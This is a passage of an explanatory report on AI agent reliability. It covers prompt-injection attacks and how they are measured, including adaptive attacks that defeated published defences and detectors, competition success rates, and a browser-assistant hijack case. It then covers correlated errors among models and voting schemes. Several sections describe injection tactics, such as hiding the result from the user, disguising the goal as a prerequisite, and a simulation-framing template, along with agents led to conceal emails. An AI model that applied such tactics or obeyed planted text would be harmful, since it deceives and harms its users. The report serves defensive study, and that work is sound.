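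Attackers commonly disguise their goal as a prerequisite for the user's task, according to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Another technique is to hide the result from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A fake marketing message in the inbox contains text that gets the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a tidy summary and misses the deadline. The user could find out what happened from the agent's log of tool calls, but few users read such logs.

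### Measuring injection

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, measures how often such attacks succeed. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack chat, a travel agency and a bank, with 97 user tasks across the four. Pairing these tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 test cases. In each case, the benchmark plants the attacker's text in something the agent will read while doing the task, such as a hotel review or a payment reference. Code then checks the simulated environment to see, for example, whether the user's booking exists and whether the attacker's transfer went through.

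The benchmark reports attack success rate, utility without an attack, and utility under attack. If the rebooking agent recognises the forum comment as hostile but abandons the booking, the harm shows up only in utility under attack.

AgentDojo's agents work through text tools, so the benchmark leaves out agents that edit code repositories or operate a screen, and an attack can succeed without being hidden. A more serious problem was that many researchers tested new defences only against the benchmark's stock attack texts, which anyone designing a defence could study beforehand.

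### Strong scores that collapsed

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Some were meant to stop *jailbreaks*, in which users themselves try to get forbidden content out of a model, and the others were meant to stop prompt injection. The researchers used *adaptive attacks*, which are designed around the defence being attacked. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how far each one got, keeps the best, revises them and tries again. The researchers ran this loop with several kinds of automated search and also held a contest with more than 500 human participants.

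Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested failed against adaptive attacks more than 90% of the time. Two of them change the prompt: Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these two defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks also defeated a defence that re-runs the planner without the user's request.

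Four of the defences were detectors, separate models that screen text for attacks. Three let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. The successful texts often looked like routine office notes. One cited a company policy requiring anyone who rescheduled a meeting to delete a certain tracking file. Nothing in such a note is suspicious on its own, and a detector strict enough to block it would also block real policies.

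The attackers had plenty of computing power, and when they attacked detectors, they could see the detector's confidence score after each try. A criminal attacking a commercial product would usually see less. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers these advantages to follow the custom in computer security of assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, so their figures can't be used to rank the 12 defences. They still consider detectors useful against careless attackers.

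A reported attack success rate depends on the attacks tried as well as the defence. A score of 1% means that a better attacker would succeed at least 1% of the time, and possibly nearly always. To interpret the score, a reader needs to know whether the attackers knew the defence, how many tries they had and whether any were human. On one subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

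### Attack success rates in 2026

Dziemian and colleagues ran a three-week competition on the platform of Gray Swan, a security company, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered tool use, coding and computer use. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also concealed it from the user in its final answer.

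Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models weren't reliably safer. Scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with attack success, and the correlation could easily have been chance. The model's family, and presumably how its developer trained it, mattered more. Written reasoning may help a little. When the researchers re-ran a set of successful attacks on Kimi K2, 30% worked with reasoning on and 35% with it off.

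Unlike most real attackers, the participants could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The researchers therefore treat the participants' success rates as an upper bound for attacks in which the attacker gets one message and can't follow up.

Developers now report injection rates in *system cards*, the safety documents they publish with new models. The table below draws on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and on press coverage of Anthropic's cards by The Decoder (*Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*) and VentureBeat (on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8).

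| Model | Test | One attempt | At least one success in many attempts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 0% | 0% in 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, no safeguards | 7.03% | – | VentureBeat |
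| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general test | – | 5.5% in 15 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general test | – | 2.0% in 15 | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own indirect attacks | 3.77% | – | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,810 collected attacks | – | 27.0% in 15 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own indirect attacks | 0.21% | – | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 collected attacks | – | 8.5% in 15 | OpenAI |

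Where the developer tested two of its models in the same way, the newer one did much better. Comparisons between different tests can be misleading. Opus 4.6 failed 0% of the time in one coding test and its successor, Opus 4.8, failed 7.03% of the time in another, but the difference probably reflects a stronger attacker more than a weaker model. The setting matters just as much. Opus 4.6 never failed in its coding test, but it failed on more than one in six single attempts when it operated a screen.

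Safeguards around the model reduce these rates but do not eliminate the problem. They lowered Opus 4.8's coding rate to 2.09% and Opus 4.6's rate for 200 attempts on a screen to 57.1%. The best result is for Opus 5 as a browser agent in Anthropic's own software, where no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent encounters, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%.

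Nasr and colleagues give some reason to trust this progress. They point out that in image recognition, adversarial training produced meaningful robustness only when it kept generating new attacks as the model learned. OpenAI trains its models this way. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for finding weaknesses. Astra learned from GPT-Red's attacks.

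But GPT-Red also supplied the attacks behind Astra's 0.21%, so that figure partly measures how well Astra resists the kind of attacker it trained against. The Gray Swan test comes from outside OpenAI, but it uses a fixed collection of attacks from competitions held in the first months of 2026, before Astra came out in September. Attacks found on weak models tend to fail on strong ones. In experiments by Dziemian and colleagues, none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who spent those months working on Astra itself might well do better than 8.5%.

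### How small rates grow

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At Astra's rate of 0.21% per attempt, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is about 3% after 15 attempts, 19% after 100 and 50% after 330. An attacker who can email an agent for free can make 330 attempts in an afternoon.

The formula overestimates the chance of a successful attack when p is an average over many situations. For Opus 4.5, with a success rate of 4.7% per attempt, it predicts 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. This is probably because some scenarios are easy to attack and others are nearly immune. If attacks succeeded on 10% of attempts in half of all scenarios and on 0.1% in the other half, the average would be about 5%, and the formula would predict near-certain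 success after 100 attempts. But by then attacks would have succeeded in almost all of the weak scenarios and few of the strong ones, or about 55% overall.

Dziemian and colleagues found a similar split. Attacks on Opus 4.5, the model with the 0.5% rate, succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. The average is therefore a poor guide for anyone running a single agent. A persistent attacker will probably succeed if the agent works in one of the weak settings, but may fail even after hundreds of attempts in a strong one.

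For every model, successful attacks increased roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, with no sign that the participants were running out of ideas.

### Why attackers are worse than noise

Retrying a failed call is the simplest remedy for random faults, but it makes injection worse. In the Princeton tests, retries got rid of about nine in ten faults, because a timeout on the first call barely changes the chance of one on the second. A hostile web page, however, is still there on the second visit, and each time the agent reads it, the attacker gets another chance to redirect its plan.

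An attacker with access to the same model can also test thousands of texts privately on a copy and plant only the one that works best. The average success rate per attempt then no longer matters, because the agent in use reads a text that has already worked. When Dziemian and colleagues re-ran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. If ten thousand agents built on one model read a page containing such a text, thousands might obey it, whereas random noise would affect a few of them, each in a different way.

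Some hostile texts work against many models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. One participant in the competition wrote a template that presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. With small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Replacing one model with another, or adding a second to watch the first, therefore protects less than it might seem to. Hostile text that reaches an agent's long-term memory can also keep working after the page is gone.

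Wang and colleagues also searched for harmful inputs to produce their tuned noise, but they finished searching before the tests began and had to keep every task solvable. An attacker can keep searching while the agent runs and does not have to leave the task solvable. An attacker also gains more from an agent that does the wrong task well than from one that fails.

### Attacks on products in use

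These rates describe what happens when someone attacks, but they don't measure how often attacks occur. As TechRepublic notes of OpenAI's figures, they also aren't the probability of a breach in a working product. Evidence from products comes mostly from security researchers who publish demonstrations of flaws. Dziemian and colleagues cite a series of these from 2024 and 2025.

An attacker may not need to persuade the model, as a case from July 2026 shows. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the firm Manifold Security found a way to hijack Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant starts any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it didn't check that a person had clicked. Another browser extension could fake a click with six lines of code and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity,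 and critical for users who had let the assistant act without asking, because it then read their data silently.

This was a demonstration, and the attack requires the victim to have installed a hostile extension. It isn't strictly prompt injection, because the attacker forges a click rather than planting text. But the mistake is the one Chu describes, since the system obeyed a command without establishing who gave it. The flaw was in ordinary code, so it could have been fixed by checking where the click came from, but not by training the model to resist hostile text.

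## Why extra planners help, and how shared errors limit them

Retry code handles most brief tool failures, but it can't help when the tools work and the planner chooses badly. Extra planners can help because they may outvote the one that erred, but they help less when planners often make the same mistake. Software engineers studied this problem with human programmers in the 1980s, and researchers are now studying it with language models.

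### How a majority vote reduces errors

Suppose three planners each decide whether the 11:15 flight fits the traveller's request, and the program goes with the majority. Each planner is wrong with probability p, and an error by one makes an error by another no more or less likely. The vote fails if exactly two planners are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

P(3) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

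With p at 20%, this comes to 9.6% + 0.8% = 10.4%, about half the error rate of a single planner. For any odd number n of planners, the formula adds up the probabilities of every possible wrong majority:

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of planners that err, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k planners out of n. A group of five planners fails 5.8% of the time. The Condorcet jury theorem shows that the failure rate approaches zero as the group grows, as long as p is below one half.

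Planners that run on the same model and read the same text are unlikely to err independently. A simple correction assumes that in a share c of cases all the planners have the same outcome, as if there were only one of them, and that they err independently in the rest:

P(n, c) = c · p + (1 − c) · P(n)

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) derives the same formula. If c is one half, a group of three planners fails 15.2% of the time and a group of five fails 12.9%. The first term stays at 10% regardless of the number of planners, so no group can fail less often than that. In this model, c is also the correlation between any two planners' errors, which is 0 when they err independently and 1 when they always err together.

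Real models can do worse than the corrected formula predicts. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama judged how questions on betting markets had turned out, and each was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been about 91% accurate, but it reached only 82.93%. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, and with c at 0.6 the formula predicts about 86%. One likely reason is that the formula only accounts for errors that all the models share or that coincide by chance. Two models can also share a mistake that the third avoids, which makes the majority vote wrong.

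### When most planners are wrong

A planner with an average error rate of 20% may still be wrong most of the time on some kinds of decision. Suppose it errs on 5% of easy decisions, which make up three quarters of the total, and on 65% of hard ones. Voting almost eliminates errors on the easy decisions but makes them more common on the hard ones, where a majority vote of three planners is wrong 72% of the time and a vote of five is wrong 76% of the time.

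| Planners | Independent errors | One shared outcome in half of cases | A quarter of decisions hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 15.2% | 18.5% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 12.9% | 19.2% |
| 7 | 3.3% | 11.7% | 20.0% |
| No limit | 0% | 10% | 25% |

In the last column, three planners are slightly better than one, seven are no better, and a very large group is worse. Adding planners makes the group's answer more predictable, which is a disadvantage when the typical planner is wrong.

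Prompt injection can make every planner wrong. Suppose the forum comment about lounge passes fools the agent's model every time. If three copies of the model read the page, all three vote to buy the pass, and adding more copies doesn't change the result. The vote can also mislead someone reviewing the log, because a unanimous decision looks more trustworthy than a single planner's.

If a less reliable text fools each copy independently 30% of the time, it wins only 21.6% of three-way votes, but at 70% it wins 78.4%. Voting therefore makes weak attacks less likely to succeed and effective ones more likely to. An attacker who can test texts privately on the same model will plant an effective one.

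### Twenty-seven programmers and one problem

The idea of voting came to software from hardware. If three identical circuits wear out at unrelated times, two will usually still work when the first fails. In *N-version programming*, several people or teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. But a fault in a program's design is present from the start. As *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes, the success of redundant hardware therefore doesn't automatically carry over to software.

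Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. The program receives radar points, checks fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked without consulting one another. Each received fifteen worked examples, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

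Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs. They counted a failure if any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas their test statistic implies about 126 if the programs had failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

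The researchers found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results after rounding. Students from different universities still made the same mistakes. When asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

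Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the formula for independent failures predicts, not that it fails. They also said their result might not hold for other programs. Supporters of the method still disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

### The same problem for coding agents

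Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They combined five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with 23 models and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 screening tests. The researchers then ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs.

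More than half of the programs (27) never failed. The others did not fail independently. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, while the model that assumed independent failures predicted 115. One very poor program inflates that prediction, because it fails so often that some of its failures would coincide with those of other programs by chance. Among the Pascal programs alone, the model predicted fewer than three joint failures, but there were 419.

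Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took each group's majority output. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of groups had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs.

Most of the fall in the average comes from the very poor program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for 218 of the average of 387 failures. In nearly every group of three that includes it, the other two members outvote it.

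Voting helped much less with the most common mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the agents' programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle can contain them, so the programs gave the wrong answer. Programs in all three languages failed on the same 419 inputs.

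The published totals are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs having this fault. A group of three fails on those inputs if at least two of its members have the fault, as 31% of the possible groups do. A program picked at random has it 37.5% of the time, so voting made only a modest difference. Larger groups would do better because only a minority of the programs have the fault, but they would do worse if 30 of the 48 had it.

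A good single program would have done better than the average vote. None of the 11 Codex programs that passed the screening ever failed, for example. But the screening could not identify the best programs. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, and even the worst program had about a one in eight chance. Voting protects against unknowingly picking a bad program. With a trusted reference program to compare against, 10,000 tests would have exposed the circle fault about 98% of the time, which would have reduced the need for voting.

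### A broader test with smaller gains

A result from one specification may depend on that specification's particular pitfalls. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models each wrote several solutions to every problem in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one that asked for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests and combined the rest in groups of three and five.

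They defined a program or group as correct on a problem if it passed every test. They then compared the gain from voting with the gain that independent failures would have produced:

effectiveness = (success of the vote − average success of its members) / (success expected under independence − average success of its members)

An effectiveness of 1 means that voting achieved the full gain expected if the programs' errors were independent, and 0 means no gain. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. Effectiveness was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five.

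Mixing models helped most. Groups of three programs from one model had an effectiveness of 0.27, compared with 0.44 for groups that mixed models. Mixing programming languages raised effectiveness from 0.37 to 0.44, and mixing prompt styles raised it only from 0.41 to 0.44. Giving three copies of a planner different instructions may therefore add little real variety.

Failures that looked different often had the same cause. Nogueira and colleagues examined roughly 650 partly correct programs by hand. For one problem, about connected values on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, without considering how the values were arranged. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, where a backup would be most useful, than on ordinary ones.

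The study by Nogueira and colleagues looks discouraging beside that of Ron and colleagues, who recommend N-version programming with agents. This is partly because the two groups compare voting with different things. Ron and colleagues compare it with the average single program, which it clearly beats. Nogueira and colleagues also find that voting beats the average, but they emphasise how much of the possible gain it misses.

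The rest comes from the very poor program. If failures in the repetition of Knight and Leveson's experiment had been independent, a group of three would have averaged less than one failure per million inputs. By that standard, voting achieved about two thirds of the possible reduction in failures. Without the very poor program, the average single program would have failed about 173 times and the average group about 136 times, only about a fifth of the possible reduction. These rough calculations use the published totals and measure average failures, whereas Nogueira and colleagues count fully correct programs. The calculations suggest that voting works better against one unusually bad member than against a mistake that many members share.

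Voting did not beat the best single choice in either study. In the contest study, the strongest pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS, the better model in that pair, reached 0.98 alone.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Using models from different companies helps avoid shared errors only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined this using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. For each pair of models, the study counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

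On the smaller leaderboard, pairs agreed on 60% of these questions on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the larger one, where most questions offered ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, which may explain part of the agreement. Even so, a vote will still select a wrong answer if all the planners choose it.

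Models from the same company agreed more on their shared errors, but accuracy had a larger effect than company. In a regression on the smaller leaderboard, an average pair from different companies agreed on about 60% of its shared errors. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on about 74%. Coming from the same company added only about two percentage points.

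Kim and colleagues also had some models grade others. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same answer. A second planner that checks the first one's work likewise misses the errors it would have made itself.

Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern in code, where stronger models shared fewer failures with other models than weaker ones did. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Weak models in the contest study often made the same elementary mistakes, such as using a method too slow for large inputs, and stronger models avoided them. In multiple choice, strong models mostly fail on difficult or misleading questions, which have few plausible wrong options, so they are more likely to pick the same one. If the official answer is itself wrong, models that all give the correct answer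 also appear to share an error. Whether stronger models make more similar errors seems to depend on the task, and nobody has measured this for planners.

Models' errors also overlap heavily in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from other questions and a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. Under the shared-outcome formula, a group of three planners, each with a 20% error rate, would fail 17.8% of the time if their error correlation were 0.77.

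### Choosing models that fail differently

A majority vote can be wrong even when one member of the group has the right answer. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) formed every possible group of three from pools of 20 to 30 models. In every group, the strongest member got some questions wrong that another member got right. Yet the majority vote beat the strongest member in only 10% of groups on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, 5% on a test of common misconceptions, and 0.6% on questions that required facts from several documents.

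The vote improves on the strongest member's answer when that member is wrong and the other two are right, and worsens it when that member is right and the other two are wrong. The second case was 2.7 to 3.9 times as common. A developer may not know in advance which model is strongest, so Donghwan Kim also used half of the questions to choose the strongest model and the rest to compare it with the vote. The vote beat the chosen model more often in this test, but still in at most about 16% of groups.

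Choosing models by how often they differ can produce a worse group. One of the diversity scores in this study counts the questions on which at least one model in a pair is wrong. Its correlation with the average error rate was between 0.97 and 0.99, so a developer who picked the group with the highest score would mostly be picking the weakest models.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that three different models of about equal quality beat three answers from the best single model by 2.7 percentage points on average. The different models' errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from one model. When models were combined regardless of quality, their vote scored 10 points below the best model in the group on a hard test. Variety seems to help only when weak models are excluded.

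Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured variety among language models without using test answers. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much smaller two models' responses became when compressed together than when compressed separately, since responses with similar structure compress well together. They then subtracted the similarity that remained after shuffling the characters, to remove the effects of length and character frequencies.

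Pairs that differed more on this measure shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten other tests. Under majority vote, the most diverse groups of five gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. They also gave slightly more correct answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6. The improvement is real but small. Tieman and Markou leave tool-using agents for later work.

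*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proposes selecting models by using a statistical description of how their errors overlap. In this description, each model's chance of error depends partly on a hidden factor that affects all of them, such as the difficulty of the question, and partly on noise specific to that model. The selection method can then favour a slightly weaker model whose errors overlap less with the others'.

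Chen's measurements show that this approach can underestimate how often all the models in a large group are wrong together. He fitted a similar statistical model to 67 models' answers to mathematics problems. It predicted that all 67 would be wrong on 2.1% of the problems, but they were all wrong on 5.2% (17 of 330). The count is small, but the statistical model also underestimated joint failure on a harder mathematics test and on programming problems.

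Comparing planners in pairs can fail to show how often a majority vote will be wrong. As an extreme example, suppose each of three planners is wrong half the time and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, as they would be if their errors were independent. All three might be wrong together a quarter of the time, with exactly one wrong otherwise, so a majority vote fails 25% of the time. With the same individual error rates and pairwise correlations, exactly two might instead be wrong three quarters of the time, with none wrong otherwise, so the vote fails 75% of the time.

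Chen therefore recommends measuring directly how often all the models in the group fail on the same task. If they all fail on a share β of tasks, no method that picks one of their answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. On the mathematics problems, the best single model scored 83.6% and the limit was 94.8%, so a perfect selector could have gained about 11 points. Voting will usually gain much less because it cannot detect when a lone dissenter is right.

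### From programs and exam answers to plans

Most of this evidence comes from tasks with one correct answer, but a planning task often has several acceptable plans. Suppose one planner chooses the 7:05 flight and two choose the 11:15 but book it through different steps. A program that compares the three plans word for word finds no majority. It needs to compare something narrower, such as the flight number or the next tool call. Whether to vote on whole plans or at each step is a separate design choice.

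Having many possible answers also helps voting in one way. The majority formula counts any two wrong planners as a wrong majority, which is correct for a yes-or-no question. But if two planners choose different wrong flights, no wrong flight gets two votes, and the program can ask the traveller. This helps only when wrong planners disagree, and the leaderboard results suggest that they often won't.

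Open-ended tasks seem to increase the chance that every model is wrong. Chen gave models the same 79 science questions in two formats. In multiple choice, at least one model was right on every question. When the models had to write their own answers, all of them were wrong on 10 of the 79, or 12.7%, though the sample is small and the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 22%. With four options, at least one model in a large group will often pick the right one by luck. A planner has no list of options that is sure to contain a good plan, so multiple-choice studies probably overstate how much extra planners can help.

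Planners also depend on input that may be wrong. In the programming experiments, every version received correct input, so the researchers could blame any failure on the program. If the flight search gives an arrival time in the wrong time zone, three planners will reject the same good flight, however capable and different they are. Changing the models won't fix this unless some planners get their information from another source. Ron and colleagues also did not test faults that occur while a program runs, such as network outages. A planner that occasionally returns a garbled plan for reasons unrelated to the task is more like a worn-out circuit, and the formula that assumes independent failures may be about right for such faults.

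Unlike Knight and Leveson's students, planners may also talk to one another. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), agents that answered in a chain or debated often succeeded and failed together more than agents that answered separately, though the effect varied between tests. It is therefore worth collecting each planner's independent answer before any discussion.

Redundant planners can also be useful without a vote. Knight and Leveson describe the flap controls of the Airbus A310, which disconnected if the outputs of two programs differed too much. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. An agent could likewise pause before an irreversible payment if two planners disagree about it. If each planner is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no decisions and their errors are independent, a wrong decision gets through in 4% of cases and the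 agent pauses in 32%. If the planners are right or wrong together in half of cases and err independently in the rest, the agent pauses in only 16% of cases, but a wrong decision gets through in 12%. If planted text misleads both planners into approving a payment, the agent makes it without pausing.

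## Several planners on one task: voting, selection and recovery

A program that runs several planners has to turn their outputs into one course of action. There are four common ways to do it.

| Design | What each planner receives | What happens next | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step-by-step voting | The current state of the task | The program counts matching proposals for the next step | One step, after which the planners vote again |
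| Plan selection | The full request | Each planner writes a complete plan, and a judge model, a test or a simulation scores it | The plan with the best score |
| Debate | The full request, then the other planners' answers | The planners revise their answers over several rounds | The result of a final vote, or a summary by another model |
| Reserve planner | The request and a record of what went wrong | The second planner starts only when a check finds that the first has failed | A plan for the rest of the task |

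The first three designs multiply the computation needed for every task. A reserve planner adds computation only after a failure, but it is useless if the failure goes undetected.

### Why plans are hard to vote on

Good plans can differ, so often no single plan has a majority. Voting on each part of a plan separately avoids this problem, but the winning parts may not fit together. Suppose the rebooking agent can pay for three extras at €70 each: a direct flight, a checked bag and a taxi to the meeting. One planner proposes the flight and the bag, another the flight and the taxi, and the third the bag and the taxi. Each plan costs €140, within the traveller's €150 limit. But each extra has two votes out of three, so voting on them separately selects all three, at a total of €210.

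Voting one step at a time avoids this trap, because every planner sees the remaining budget before it votes again. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) describes other difficulties with stepwise voting for agents that operate websites. Many steps are obvious, such as pressing "submit", and extra votes on them waste money. On hard steps, the votes may scatter over so many options that winning the vote is little evidence that an option is the right step. One alternative is an arbiter, a further model call that reads the candidate steps and picks one. The spread of the first few votes also helps predict which steps will benefit from more effort, so a program can save its extra planners for those.

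### A million steps without an error

The most striking result for step-by-step voting comes from MAKER, a system that Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied to the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Leading models that write out the whole solution usually manage five or six disks and fail beyond that.

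MAKER assigns each model call a single move. The call receives the rules, a written strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER leaves out the rest of the history, which avoids the harm that Sinha and colleagues traced to a record of earlier mistakes.

For each move, the program keeps asking for votes until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and, as the worst case, all wrong votes agree with one another. If the right answer wins after n wrong votes, it has n + k right ones. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and that sequence is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k. Since the factor is the same for every such pair, the right answer wins with probability

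1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Raising this to the power s gives the chance of getting s steps right in a row. At p = 0.9, a single planner has practically no chance of completing 1,000 steps. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance to about 25%, a lead of four to 86%, and a lead of five to 98%. Increasing the required lead from three to five raises the average number of votes per step only from about 3.7 to 6.2.

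Waiting for a lead is also more efficient than taking a fixed number of votes. At p = 0.9, a majority of five is wrong on 0.86% of steps, while a lead of three is wrong on 0.14% and needs fewer votes on average, because the program collects more votes only when the early ones disagree.

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Voting on longer subtasks or whole plans costs much more, because two votes count as the same answer only if they match at every step. With m steps per subtask, the cost contains a factor of 1/p^(m−1). At p = 0.9, this factor is about 2.6 for ten steps and 175 for fifty.

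MAKER also discards any reply that is too long or breaks the required format before it counts as a vote, and asks again instead of trying to repair it. In trials, the error rate was around one in a thousand for short replies but about one in ten for replies longer than roughly 700 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Long replies were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. But without the filter, the first two votes on a step were both wrong far more often than independent errors would explain, and discarding malformed replies removed many of these shared errors.

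The final run used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, with a lead of three votes and a limit of 750 tokens per reply. It made every move correctly. With one error in a thousand votes, the formula gives a lead of two only about a 35% chance of completing the puzzle, against 99.9% for a lead of three. The value of p is not the same at every step. One move, for example, took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason.

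The task suited the method unusually well, with advantages that rebooking a flight, for example, lacks. The prompt contained the strategy, so the planners only had to carry it out. A few lines of text described the whole state of the puzzle. Each step had one correct move, and answers could be compared exactly. Because the researchers knew the correct moves, they could measure p in advance on 10,000 sample steps. No tool failed, and nothing changed between moves.

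Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that finding the steps is a separate problem from executing them. In early experiments on multiplying large numbers, they had some agents propose ways to split the problem and others vote on the proposals, and they call the results promising. The formula also requires the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one. A larger lead does not correct mistakes that most planners share, such as the circle fault in the programs that Ron and colleagues tested.

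### Choosing among complete plans

If a reliable test exists, a correct answer doesn't need a majority. When each attempt succeeds independently 20% of the time, at least one of ten succeeds 89% of the time, and the test will identify it. A majority vote among the same ten would nearly always fail.

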